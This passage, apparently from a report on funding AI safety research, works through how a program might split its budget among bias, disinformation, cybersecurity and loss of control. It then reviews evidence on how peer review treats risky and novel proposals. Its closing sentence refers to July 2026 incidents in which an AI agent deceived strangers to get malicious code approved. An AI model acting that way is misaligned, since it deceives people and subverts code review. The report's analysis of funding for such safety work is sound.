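*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different calculation. It assumes a 3% discount rate and AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year, and finds that only a risk of immediate extinction below 0.28% would be worth accepting for such growth. Even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove it. That is the value of removing the whole risk, so it doesn't show that any particular grant is worth its cost.

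A funder that gives priority to people harmed now should give present harms an explicit weight. If reviewers instead lower their estimate of the probability of loss of control, they mix a moral view with a view of the evidence.

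## Splitting a fixed budget between categories

A project's value depends on what else gets funded, so even perfect estimates of what each project is worth on its own are not enough to divide a budget. Suppose a program can fund two of three projects. Two are benchmarks for the same dialect, worth 10 and 9 units on their own, and the third is an oversight project worth 6. A panel that ranks the projects one by one picks both benchmarks. But once the first benchmark exists, the second adds only 3 units, so the pair is worth 13, while the better benchmark and the oversight project together are worth 16.

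To find the better pair, the panel has to judge the whole portfolio, meaning all the projects a program funds, considered together. The same effect appears when several teams work on one problem. If each has an independent 30% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two teams and about 66% with three. The third team adds about half as much as the first. Economists call this diminishing returns. The marginal value of spending in a category is the good the next dollar would do, given what is already spent there.

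### The marginal-value rule

With diminishing returns, a fixed budget does the most good when the last dollar spent in each funded category does the same amount of good. If the last dollar spent on cybersecurity does more good than the last dollar spent on countering disinformation, the funder can do better by moving money from disinformation to cybersecurity. Each dollar moved lowers the marginal value of cybersecurity spending and raises that of disinformation spending, until the two are equal and moving more no longer helps. A category gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

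In symbols, let x be the spending in a category, w the rating of its importance and f(x) the curve that relates spending to results. The total to maximize is

w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + w₃f(x₃) + w₄f(x₄)

and it is greatest when w × f′(x) is the same in every category that gets money, where f′ is the slope of the curve.

Suppose the Canadian program still had its whole $27 million to divide among bias, disinformation, cybersecurity and loss of control, and rated loss of control at 3 and each of the others at 1. At equal spending, the next dollar on loss of control would do three times as much good as the next dollar on any other category. The best split depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as spending on a category rises.

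| Returns | Value of spending x | Marginal value | Loss of control | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good) | w × ln x | w ÷ x | $13.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Square root (four times the money does twice the good) | w × √x | w ÷ 2√x | $20.25 million | $2.25 million |
| Constant (every dollar does the same good) | w × x | w | $27 million | $0 |

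With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does the same good in every category when spending is proportional to the rating, so loss of control gets half the budget. With square-root returns, spending should be proportional to the square of the rating, which gives loss of control three quarters. With constant returns, a dollar spent on loss of control always does three times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere, so loss of control gets the whole budget.

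The curvature of returns therefore matters as much as the rating. Under logarithmic returns, loss of control would get $20.25 million only if the panel rated it at 9. Switching from logarithmic to square-root returns has the same effect as tripling the rating, and a panel could do so without noticing that it had made a decision.

Moderate mistakes waste fairly little money, though. If returns follow the square root of spending, the logarithmic split does as much good as $25.2 million spent perfectly. An even split, or spending everything on loss of control, would do only as much good as $20.25 million spent perfectly. The loss is greater if returns hardly diminish. With constant returns, the logarithmic split does only as much good as $18 million spent entirely on loss of control.

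The rule also fails when a category needs a large sum, say $5 million for a laboratory, before it produces anything. The first dollars do no good and the later ones do a lot. The funder will never discover this by moving a dollar at a time, so they have to compare whole plans, with and without the laboratory.

### Which curve is realistic

Nobody has measured the curve relating spending to benefit in AI safety research. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives the best-known argument for a particular shape. It models a research field as a collection of separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, with about as many costing between $10,000 and $100,000 to solve as between $100,000 and $1 million. It also assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easy problems then spend ten times as much on each new batch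 for roughly the same benefit, so total benefit grows logarithmically with spending.

Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who don't know how difficult each problem is and work on all of them at once. Returns then fall more slowly. In one of his spreadsheet models, with 100 problems, doubling spending from 1,000 units to 2,000 cuts the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would halve it. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He suspects that much of the difference comes from the model running out of problems, which rarely happens in real fields.

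The argument fits research on bias better than research on loss of control. Speech researchers have many dialects and systems to work through, which resemble the separate problems in his argument. He warns that the approximation can fail early in a field and when one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and research on controlling advanced agents may meet both conditions. A logarithmic curve also makes the first dollar in any category almost infinitely valuable, so a funder that uses one will always have a reason to spend something on every neglected category it can name.

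Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* offers a rougher illustration, suggesting that ten times as much money in one area might do only twice as much good. If that ratio held at every level of spending, loss of control would get about $16.6 million of the $27 million and the other categories about $3.5 million each. This split falls between the logarithmic and square-root cases, and a program with no better evidence could reasonably start there, although the ratio is illustrative and wasn't measured.

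Diminishing returns also reduce the effect of disagreements about ratings, but don't eliminate it. Under a logarithmic curve, a panelist who rates loss of control at 0.1 would give it about $0.9 million, and one who rates it at 10 would give it about $20.8 million. Those ratings differ by a factor of 100, and expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by even more.

### Money from other funders

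The value of an extra dollar in a category depends on everything already spent there, including by other funders. Funders call a category neglected when others spend little on it, and a program can be right to spend more on a neglected category than on a more important one.

Suppose the program splits its $27 million between only two categories, rated 1 and 3, both with logarithmic returns. If nobody else funds either, it should put $6.75 million into the first and $20.25 million into the second. Now suppose outsiders already spend $100 million on the second. The marginal value of the program's spending there starts at 3/100, or 0.030. The marginal value of the first category is still 1/27, or about 0.037, after the program has put all its money there. The first category should therefore get the whole budget, although it is rated a third as highly.

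The program's budget and outside spending total $127 million. The ideal split would give the second category three quarters of this, about $95 million. Outsiders have already spent more than that on it, so the program would give it nothing. The program would contribute if its own budget were above $33.3 million, if outside spending on the category were below $81 million, or if the rating were above about 3.7.

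All of this assumes that a dollar of outside spending fully replaces a dollar of the program's own. If only part of the outside spending substitutes for the program's, the answer changes quickly.

| Share of the outside $100 million that substitutes for the program's money | First category (rated 1) | Second category (rated 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $27 million | $0 |
| 50% | $19.25 million | $7.75 million |
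| 20% | $11.75 million | $15.25 million |
| None | $6.75 million | $20.25 million |

How a national program splits its budget depends on its purpose. If Canada wants the world to have a reliable way of overseeing agents, a method published by a team in London is as useful as one from Toronto, and outside funding is a close substitute for Canada's own. If it wants people in Canada who can train students and advise ministers, research abroad helps much less. A company's research on its own models may also stay unpublished, and a government that wants to check the company's claims can't rely on the company to fund the checks.

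Some outside money reaches Canadian researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn on his giving, can recommend charities in any country that the United States doesn't consider an adversary. Its 2025 grants included $101,000 for an AI safety group at the University of Toronto, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. That is roughly the size of one CIFAR catalyst grant, so this source alone could not replace a national program.

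Other funders may also change their plans in response. If the program pays for a project that a foundation would otherwise have funded, the foundation can move its money to the next project on its list, so the program has in effect paid for that project, whatever it is. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by one of the fund's own grant evaluators, says evaluators give this effect too little attention. It also reports that Good Ventures is often happy for other funders to skip the organizations Good Ventures fully supports and back good projects it won't fund. A public program could likewise look for control research that private donors avoid.

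Public and private money can also reinforce each other. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Just over half of the Toronto grant was such a pledge. Where a public grant counts toward a match, it brings in private money, and the program should spend more on the category than the neglectedness calculation suggests. A program therefore has to check for substitution project by project, because a field-wide total hides both effects.

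### Dividing the money among outlooks

The marginal-value rule requires ratings on a common scale, and people who disagree about ethics may not accept any such scale. Worldview diversification divides a budget without one. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now named Coefficient Giving, uses "worldview" to mean a highly debatable set of beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can be about morality, such as how much future people count, or about facts, such as whether anyone can foresee a new kind of disaster.

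The funder lists the outlooks it finds plausible, gives each a share of the budget according to how credible it seems, and spends each share on whatever looks best under that outlook. It can revise the shares as its beliefs change. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four outlooks, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people.

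An AI safety program might use two outlooks. One gives priority to people whom AI already harms and to results that researchers can measure, and the other gives priority to preventing irreversible disasters. If the program finds them credible in the ratio 60 to 40, it allocates $16.2 million to the first and $10.8 million to the second. Either share can go to any category, so this split is different from one between present harms and loss of control. After the incidents of July 2026, for example, someone who cares only about present harms could still fund the monitoring of agents.

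Coefficient Giving argues that the outlooks differ on what kind of thing matters, so there is no neutral way to compare the value of their results. It adds that splitting money can make sense even with a common scale, because each outlook has a limited number of excellent projects. Coefficient Giving splits its own money this way, but it acknowledges that a funder doing so would do less good if one outlook offered far better opportunities, and that the usual reason investors diversify, the fear of ruin, hardly applies to a philanthropist. It suggests that smaller donors may do well to concentrate on one area, and a program with $27 million to spend over more than four years is small by Coefficient Giving's standards. But a public program with a mandate to cover several hazards is less free to concentrate than a private donor.

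The method's weak point is choosing the shares, and Coefficient Giving admits that it has no precise formula for this. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) described the method for Open Philanthropy and said that it does not require equal shares. If shares were equal, an advocate could increase an outlook's funding by listing it as two slightly different versions.

Fixed shares can also leave everyone worse off than necessary, as *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) points out. Suppose there are two outlooks, one focused on present harms and one on disaster, and each outlook's share pays for one project. Under the present-harms outlook, one speech project is worth 10 and another is worth 9. Under the disaster outlook, the first is worth nothing, but the second is worth 4 because its auditing software also works on agents. Two control projects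 are worth 10 and 9 under the disaster outlook, and 0 and 4 under the present-harms outlook. If each share goes to its outlook's favorite project, the total value is 10 under each outlook. If each share goes to the second choice instead, the total is 9 plus 4, or 13, under each.

A staff member or panelist could represent each outlook and trade with the others to reach the better result. Sempere accepts that trading would probably fix this flaw, but he sees it as a patch on a poor design. He would instead estimate the relative value of projects in different areas, then set budgets so that an extra dollar would do as much good in any area or year. This would find every such improvement, but it requires a common scale, which defenders of splitting the budget say doesn't exist. Trading seems more practical for a program whose panelists disagree about ethics, because each side only has to know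 what it would accept in exchange.

### Minimum shares

A program can also guarantee each category a minimum sum and open the rest of the budget to competition, as in the earlier example with two reserved grants for each hazard. If a category has too few good proposals to use its minimum, the leftover money goes into the open pool.

Guaranteeing each category a minimum can reduce the harm from a wrong rating. Suppose the program guarantees each category $3 million and has $15 million left to allocate. With logarithmic returns and a rating of 3 for loss of control, the guarantee changes nothing, because every category would get more than $3 million anyway. With square-root returns, loss of control gets $18 million instead of $20.25 million. If the rating was right, the program then does as much good as $26.8 million spent perfectly, so the guarantee costs the equivalent of about $0.2 million.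 If loss of control deserved the same rating as the others, the guarantee lets the program do as much good as $22.3 million spent perfectly, up from $20.25 million. With constant returns, the guarantee costs the equivalent of $6 million if the rating was right.

Reviewers may undo a guaranteed minimum by marking down a category in the open competition because it "already has its money", which turns the minimum into a maximum. Minimums also don't reflect outside spending unless someone adjusts them, and if many categories have minimums, these can use up the budget before the open competition begins.

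The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried a loose version of a fixed split. In 2024 it added a fairness track and a freedom track to its main track, each with its own three reviewers. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that politically divided reviewers may neglect a value that would benefit everyone, and that reviewers who hold the value can correct this. The fund estimated in advance how much each track would recommend but let reviewers consider applications outside their own track. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the 2025 counterpart give the results.

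| Track of the reviewers | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $3–10 million | $11.78 million | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Fairness | $1–3 million | $2.26 million | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Freedom | $1–3 million | $3.29 million | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's freedom reviewers recommended more than three times the top of their range, while its fairness reviewers recommended less than the bottom of theirs. All the reviewers together recommended $11.82 million for applications flagged for freedom, so at least $2.17 million of the freedom reviewers' recommendations went to applications without that flag. The fund acknowledges that this made the tracks less meaningful.

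Separate reviewers still helped some projects. A laboratory for responsible AI at Cornell University got $170,000, all of it from the fairness reviewers. But the amount for each track was an estimate that reviewers could exceed or fall short of, so no category was guaranteed its share. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the tracks and added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at an estimated $2–4 million each. Applications to each of these rounds compete only with one another and are judged by reviewers chosen for the subject, so the rounds are much closer to budgets reserved for a single category.

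### The S-process

The fund combines its reviewers' opinions using the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation), which applies the marginal-value rule to a group of people who disagree. Each reviewer, called a recommender, draws a curve for every application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it trusts each of them with the next dollar. An algorithm then simulates the recommenders taking turns giving small sums to whichever application their own curves show would do the most good with the next dollar. The recommenders discuss the provisional results and adjust their curves, and the funder can make final changes.

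In a small example, two recommenders have $300,000 each and take turns giving $100,000. The table shows how much they value each successive $100,000 a project receives from either of them.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A, dialect project | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommender A, oversight project | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Recommender B, dialect project | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender B, oversight project | 10 | 7 | 3 |

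A gives the first $100,000 to the dialect project, which A values at 9, and B gives the next $100,000 to the oversight project, which B values at 10. A then gives the oversight project its second $100,000, A's best remaining option at 6. B gives it a third $100,000, which B values at 3, and A gives the dialect project its second, which A values at 5. B sees no value in any remaining option and keeps the last $100,000. The dialect project ends up with $200,000 and the oversight project with $300,000.

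The dialect project got money despite B's low opinion of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. The algorithm compares values only within one person's curves, so A's 9 and B's 10 don't have to mean the same thing. The funder weighs the recommenders against each other when it decides how far to trust each of them. In a program with a mixed budget, the split between present harms and loss of control would therefore depend largely on who the recommenders were and how much money each controlled.

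The fund also gives some weight to broad support by running a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. In 2025 this recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research nonprofit. No single track accounted for more than $170,000.

The example also shows how someone could cheat. If A pretended to see no value in oversight, B would pay for all of it, A would put all $300,000 into the dialect project, and both projects would be fully funded. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in four of the fund's rounds, says that people can game the process somewhat, but not without making it obvious. He credits the fund with getting everyone to cooperate and shutting out those who don't. Such cooperation may be harder to maintain among strangers who compete for a public budget on behalf of their own fields.

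Honest recommenders can also draw curves that don't match their views. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced recommender whose curves assigned no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and who changed some of them after a colleague objected. A commenter who may have been that recommender replied that the figures made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the critique. Mowshowitz sees a related problem in making a single marginal value reflect many conflicting considerations. In a program like Canada's, one number would have to reflect the size of a hazard, the quality of a team and the likely response of other funders.

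The workload makes this worse. The 2026 round had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, and the fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more, sometimes several times as much. In response to the critique, the fund's organizers said that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the closer investigation.

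A panel that draws curves is also limited to the projects that apply. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the method with a permanent foundation, whose staff can follow a grantee for years and attach conditions to grants. A commenter adds that a foundation can decide that a project should exist and look for someone to do it. The organizers answer that three to six recommenders usually return each year and that permanent staff preserve some knowledge. But a program that received no good proposals on cybersecurity would still need someone with the authority to seek them out.

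Habryka (2026), who helped develop the fund's software, announced a successor in *Lightcone Commons*. Participants fund their favorite project until they value another dollar there only as much as a dollar for their second favorite, and then fund both. When several want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the participant with the higher limit pays the rest. Splitting costs makes the order in which participants give matter less, but a participant who hides an interest in a project still leaves others to pay for it. The platform also pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to draw curves that overstate the value of further funding.

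### Projects that serve several categories

All these methods work poorly for a project that belongs to more than one category. Consider a tool for monitoring AI agents that costs $1 million. Suppose the best specialized projects in cybersecurity and in loss of control each do 1 unit of good for the same money. The tool does 0.8 units of good against cyberattacks and 0.7 against loss of control. If each category has a separate budget, the tool ranks below the specialized project in both, even though it does 1.5 units of good in total, more than either specialized project.

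The program should therefore add the benefits, as long as they are different benefits. If the tool stops an agent from breaking into a company, reviewers in both categories might count the same prevented break-in. Suppose 0.3 units of benefit are counted twice in this way. The true total is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3, or 1.2, and the tool still wins, though it would lose if the overlap were more than 0.5.

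The program pays the cost only once, however. Counting the full $1 million under both headings makes total spending look larger than the budget and each category look better funded than it is. Two separate budgets could instead split the cost in proportion to the benefits, with about $533,000 coming from cybersecurity and $467,000 from loss of control. Each would get more benefit per dollar than from its best specialized project, even after half of the overlap is deducted from its benefit.

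A joint project also changes how the rest of the budget should be divided. Suppose a $3 million monitoring program helps cybersecurity and loss of control as much as spending $3 million on each separately. The $3 million then counts twice, so the $27 million budget is equivalent to $30 million of separate spending. With logarithmic returns and the earlier ratings, the best split of that $30 million is $15 million for loss of control and $5 million for each of the other categories. Since the monitoring program already provides $3 million of value to both, loss of control gets another $12 million and cybersecurity another $2 million. That leaves $5 million each for bias and disinformation, up from $4.5 million, even though the monitoring program isn't aimed at either.

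Applicants will notice if a funder rewards projects that benefit both categories. In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applications flagged for both fairness and freedom received $10.71 million, while those flagged for only one of them received $4.71 million. The fund reports joint applications separately, so it doesn't count any dollar twice. But applicants can easily tick a second box, and the figures don't show how many of these projects served both values. A program could ask applicants to name a user in each category who has agreed to try the results, and give no credit for a category without one.

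## What experiments show about peer review and risky research

Every way of dividing a budget depends on reviewers, whether they score proposals or draw curves. Scientists have long complained that reviewers penalize risky research. Research on loss of control is often not risky, even though the danger it studies is unprecedented, so this complaint may apply to it less than people who work on it might expect.

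### Risk, novelty and hazards without precedent

Project risk is the chance that a project fails, and novelty is how far its idea departs from what researchers have tried before. Neither depends on whether the hazard the project addresses has ever occurred.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) use the cause of stomach ulcers to separate risk from novelty in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* Doctors had blamed stress and acid for decades when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium in 1984. Their idea was very novel but easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. Risky research can also be old. Franzoni (2023) notes in *Funding risky research* that many lines of research are risky because earlier attempts failed.

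A technically safe project can still endanger a researcher's career. Ignaz Semmelweis took little technical risk when he urged nineteenth-century doctors to wash their hands, but he contradicted prevailing medical opinion. A researcher who studies how people might lose control of AI agents is in a similar position if colleagues think the subject is science fiction.

| Invented project | Project risk | Novelty | Has the hazard occurred? |
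|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a common speech tool's errors on one more dialect | Low | Low | Yes, daily |
| Build a detector for deepfakes from generators that don't exist yet | High | Low | Yes, often |
| Interview the engineers who monitor AI agents | Low | Low | Not in full |
| Prove that an oversight method will hold for far more capable agents | High | High | Not in full |

The interview project is very unlikely to fail, although it concerns the most speculative hazard in the table. Studies of peer review have measured project risk and novelty, mostly in medicine. None of those described here compares proposals on present harms with proposals on possible future harms.

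### Renewal rates at NIH

If reviewers punish risk, the effect should show when scientists apply to renew their grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for it in the R01, the standard grant that NIH, the US funder of medical research, gives to scientists who run their own laboratories. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. Each cycle is one period of funding for one investigator, who can compete for another when it ends, and 45.2% of the cycles led to another.

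NIH doesn't make rejected applications public, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used the papers from each funded cycle to judge how risky the work had been, then checked whether NIH renewed the grant. They controlled for the group that reviewed the grant and for the investigator's age, citations and earlier funding, among other things. The table shows, in percentage points, how renewal rates for the safest and riskiest tenths of grants differed from the rate for those in between.

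| Measure of risk | How they measured it | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance between the grant's most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the investigator | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other funded researcher in the same review group was using | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

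On every measure, more than half of the gap comes from the success of the safest grants. For disruption, the share is four fifths, and the most disruptive grants did slightly better than those just below them. NIH's reviewers seem to favor very safe work at least as much as they penalize risky work, so even a project of ordinary risk is at a disadvantage.

Pivoting hurt investigators even when NIH had agreed to it. Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants whose original proposals announced a change of direction with grants whose proposals stayed close to the investigator's earlier work. The penalty for pivoting was about the same in both groups.

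These are correlations, and a grant with one excellent paper and several poor ones counts as risky even though reviewers may have refused to renew it because of the poor papers. When Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for the number and quality of publications, some of the gaps shrank but none disappeared. They also can't distinguish rejected investigators from those who never applied, though in 2015 the success rate among applicants was close to the renewal rate in their data, which suggests that most investigators applied. The true penalty for risk could be larger than measured, because reviewers may have already turned away the riskiest proposals in the first round.

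### Novel ideas get a mixed reception

In the same data, NIH renewed novel grants more often, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a grant as novel if its papers combined medical keywords that had first appeared together within the previous three years.

An experiment at an American medical school found that reviewers gave lower scores to more novel research proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, with cash prizes and a chance at $1 million in grants, and reported the results in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities, and the reviewers never met.

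Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the expected score by 2.7 points, but nearly all of that drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the rest, a little more novelty raised the score. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's rank by an average of seven places out of 150.

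The two results on novelty may be compatible. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that were new but already in print. Reviewers may like ideas that a few others have begun to explore but distrust ideas that nobody has explored. That would favor research on overseeing today's agents over a first attempt at a method for agents that don't exist yet.

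The experiment also showed that reviewers give lower scores to proposals in their own specialty. Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of each proposal with those of each reviewer's papers. Reviewers whose work was furthest from the proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, this effect is causal. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems, and they found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. They could not assign novelty at random, though, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

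European grant records are mostly consistent with the experiment. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, survey eight studies of American and European funders. At the European Research Council, which set out to fund risky work with high potential, applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants. The effect was stronger for younger applicants, except those at top institutions. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found that novel scientists were more likely to apply to a Swiss program but got lower ratings and less funding. Both studies measured the novelty of applicants' past work, so reviewers may have been reacting to the applicant rather than the proposal.

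*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found the reverse pattern in peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when their reviewers were no more enthusiastic. A manuscript reports finished work, so most of the project risk has gone by the time an editor sees it. Still, fear of failure does not seem to be the only reason grant reviewers dislike novelty, since doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty in the medical school experiment.

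AI may soon make novelty harder to study. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that American grant writers' use of language models rose sharply after late 2022, and that proposals with more AI involvement were consistently less distinctive. Most of the evidence on novelty predates this change. A measure based on a proposal's wording might now partly reflect whether the applicant used a chatbot.

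### How faults come to outweigh strengths

Experiments with invented proposals can show how reviewers respond to a weakness once they see it. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score two short summaries of medical proposals, like those a panelist hears from a colleague who has read the full application. One summary had no weaknesses. The other included a risk from the method, the lead researcher's inexperience, or both, but still called the work innovative and the research environment excellent.

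Most reviewers gave the flawed proposal a worse overall score. The share was 65% when the risk lay in the researcher, 79% when it lay in the method and 88% when it lay in both. Funders want reviewers to notice such flaws, but they should worry that the flaws also affected other scores. Reviewers marked down the research environment, even though it was equally good in every summary. Significance and innovation also counted for less in the overall score when a proposal had a flaw.

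Gallo and Schmaling suggest that reviewers had more information about the risks than about the benefits. The summary with a risky method explained that side effects found in the first stage would prevent the later stages, but it described the benefit only as "high potential for translational impact". Many proposals on loss of control have the same imbalance, because a team can explain exactly how its experiment might fail but not which disaster the work would prevent.

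The experiment was a simplified version of grant review. Participants never saw a full proposal, and half finished in 13 minutes or less. Fewer than 8% of the people invited from either source completed it. Gallo and Schmaling also varied only the risks, so they can't say whether a more detailed account of the benefits would have offset those risks. Scores varied more as risk increased, which hurts a proposal when a funder rewards consistently high ratings. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) makes the same point about novel ideas.

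Reviewers' overall scores also depend heavily on methods in real grant reviews. Franzoni reports an analysis of 2,105 reviews for a Swedish funder between 2011 and 2017. Technical quality had a weight of 0.60 in the overall score, relevance for society 0.27 and the lead researcher's qualifications 0.15. CIFAR's published weights would prevent that imbalance, since they give societal impact more weight than feasibility.

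A single score for impact can also hide from the panel which projects might lead to a breakthrough. Suppose a reviewer thinks one project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units and another is certain to produce a result worth 5. Both have an expected value of 5, so a careful reviewer gives them the same score. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that reviewers' forms hide such differences even when the reviewers have noticed them.

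Discussion seems to make panels more cautious. For *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, Oxley (2025) observed 75 panels and interviewed 82 panelists over three years, in eight competitions run by five national, Nordic and European funders. Panelists paid more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and preferred certain results to uncertain ones. Discussion tended to strengthen both habits.

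Oxley found that the funders' own rules made this worse. Some scoring guides defined a top proposal as one without faults. Where success rates were low, panelists came to see their job as rejecting proposals and looked for reasons to do it. This can happen in contests like Britain's two AI safety competitions, which each funded fewer than one applicant in twelve. Her study covers an unusually large number of panels, but it doesn't measure how many awards changed as a result.

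Franzoni and Veugelers describe a 2026 study that measured the effect of review panels at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score and budget. The usual success rate was 21.4%, so this reduced a novel proposal's chances by about a twelfth. The panels were evidently responding to something the written scores had not captured, which could have been a real weakness in the proposals.

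### When caution is justified

A reviewer who marks down a risky proposal may be right. Researchers can be overconfident about their own projects, and a public funder has to answer for its failures. Franzoni and Veugelers also cite research showing that the impact of scientists' work falls steeply as they move further from what they did before. In chemistry, work in unexplored areas was more likely to have a high impact, but it failed so often that safer work was better for the researcher.

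Novel proposals don't always produce better results either. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined American grants for education research and found that a proposal's novelty was only weakly and inconsistently related to how much the funding improved a scholar's publications and citations. If the same were true of AI safety, penalizing novel proposals would do little harm by those measures.

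A small program has more reason for caution than NIH. A large funder can accept many failures because a few successes will make up for them. If each project has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 100 projects will almost certainly succeed. But eight such projects, the number CIFAR funded in its second catalyst round, have a 43% chance of all failing.

NIH's special programs for risky research are very small, so they are a weak justification for being strict elsewhere. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe the main ones as only a fraction of NIH funding, and Franzoni and Veugelers put their share at about 0.15% of what NIH spends on outside research.

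Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two kinds of evidence that the penalty is too large. First, they argue that a funder should tolerate the most risk where it knows least about a project's value, because it can learn the most from trying those projects. NIH instead penalized risk more heavily for new investigators on most of the measures. New investigators also have trouble avoiding the penalty, since they often have to move away from their mentors' work to establish themselves.

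The same argument applies to novel research, but the evidence is weaker. The penalty was larger for novel work on two measures, pivoting and standing out, but no different on the other two. In a more recent summary of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt say only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also examined grants that NIH did renew. Among these, patents cited the papers from riskier grants more often, on all four measures. One of the four results reversed when they controlled for how productive the first cycle had been. If risky grants that succeed turn out better than safe ones, reviewers may have held them to a higher standard.

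This comparison can mislead even without that reversal. Suppose reviewers renew every grant worth more than 5 units. Three safe grants are worth 4, 6 and 7, and three risky ones are worth 1, 3 and 12. The renewed safe grants are worth 6.5 on average and the renewed risky grant is worth 12, even though reviewers held all six to the same standard. Patents also measure commercial use, so they might miss a valuable method for helping people keep control of AI agents. The case that reviewers are too hard on newcomers is therefore stronger than the case that they are too hard on risk in general.

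### How people misjudge rare harms

Reviewers also have to judge the hazard, and people both overestimate and underestimate rare harms. Those who rely on experience usually underestimate them, because most people have never experienced one. If a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a person has an 82% chance of seeing none in a 20-year career. Nobody has experienced a full loss of control, so a reviewer who waits for a precedent will treat the risk as zero.

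People also tend to avoid options whose odds they don't know, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. Boudreau and colleagues mention it as a reason novel proposals might score badly. It could affect a proposal on loss of control even if the project were sure to succeed, because the value of the result depends on a probability that experts disagree about.

People make the opposite error when they read about a small probability instead of learning it from experience. Bhargava and Hyde (2023) list the "disproportionate weighting of unlikely outcomes" as one explanation for why people avoid risks. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. In their 1992 version, a typical person weighs a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, and a 0.1% chance as if it were about 0.8%. A reviewer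 who weighed loss of control this way would overvalue the control project in the earlier example by a factor of four to eight.

Those figures come from choices about money with stated odds, so they are a poor guide to how large a grant panel's error would be. They do suggest that presentation matters. Reviewers may give too much weight to a proposal that describes a frightening scenario and assigns it a 1% probability, and too little to the same proposal without a scenario or a number. The incidents of July 2026 probably made overweighting more likely, because reviewers can now picture an agent that deceives strangers to get malicious code approved.

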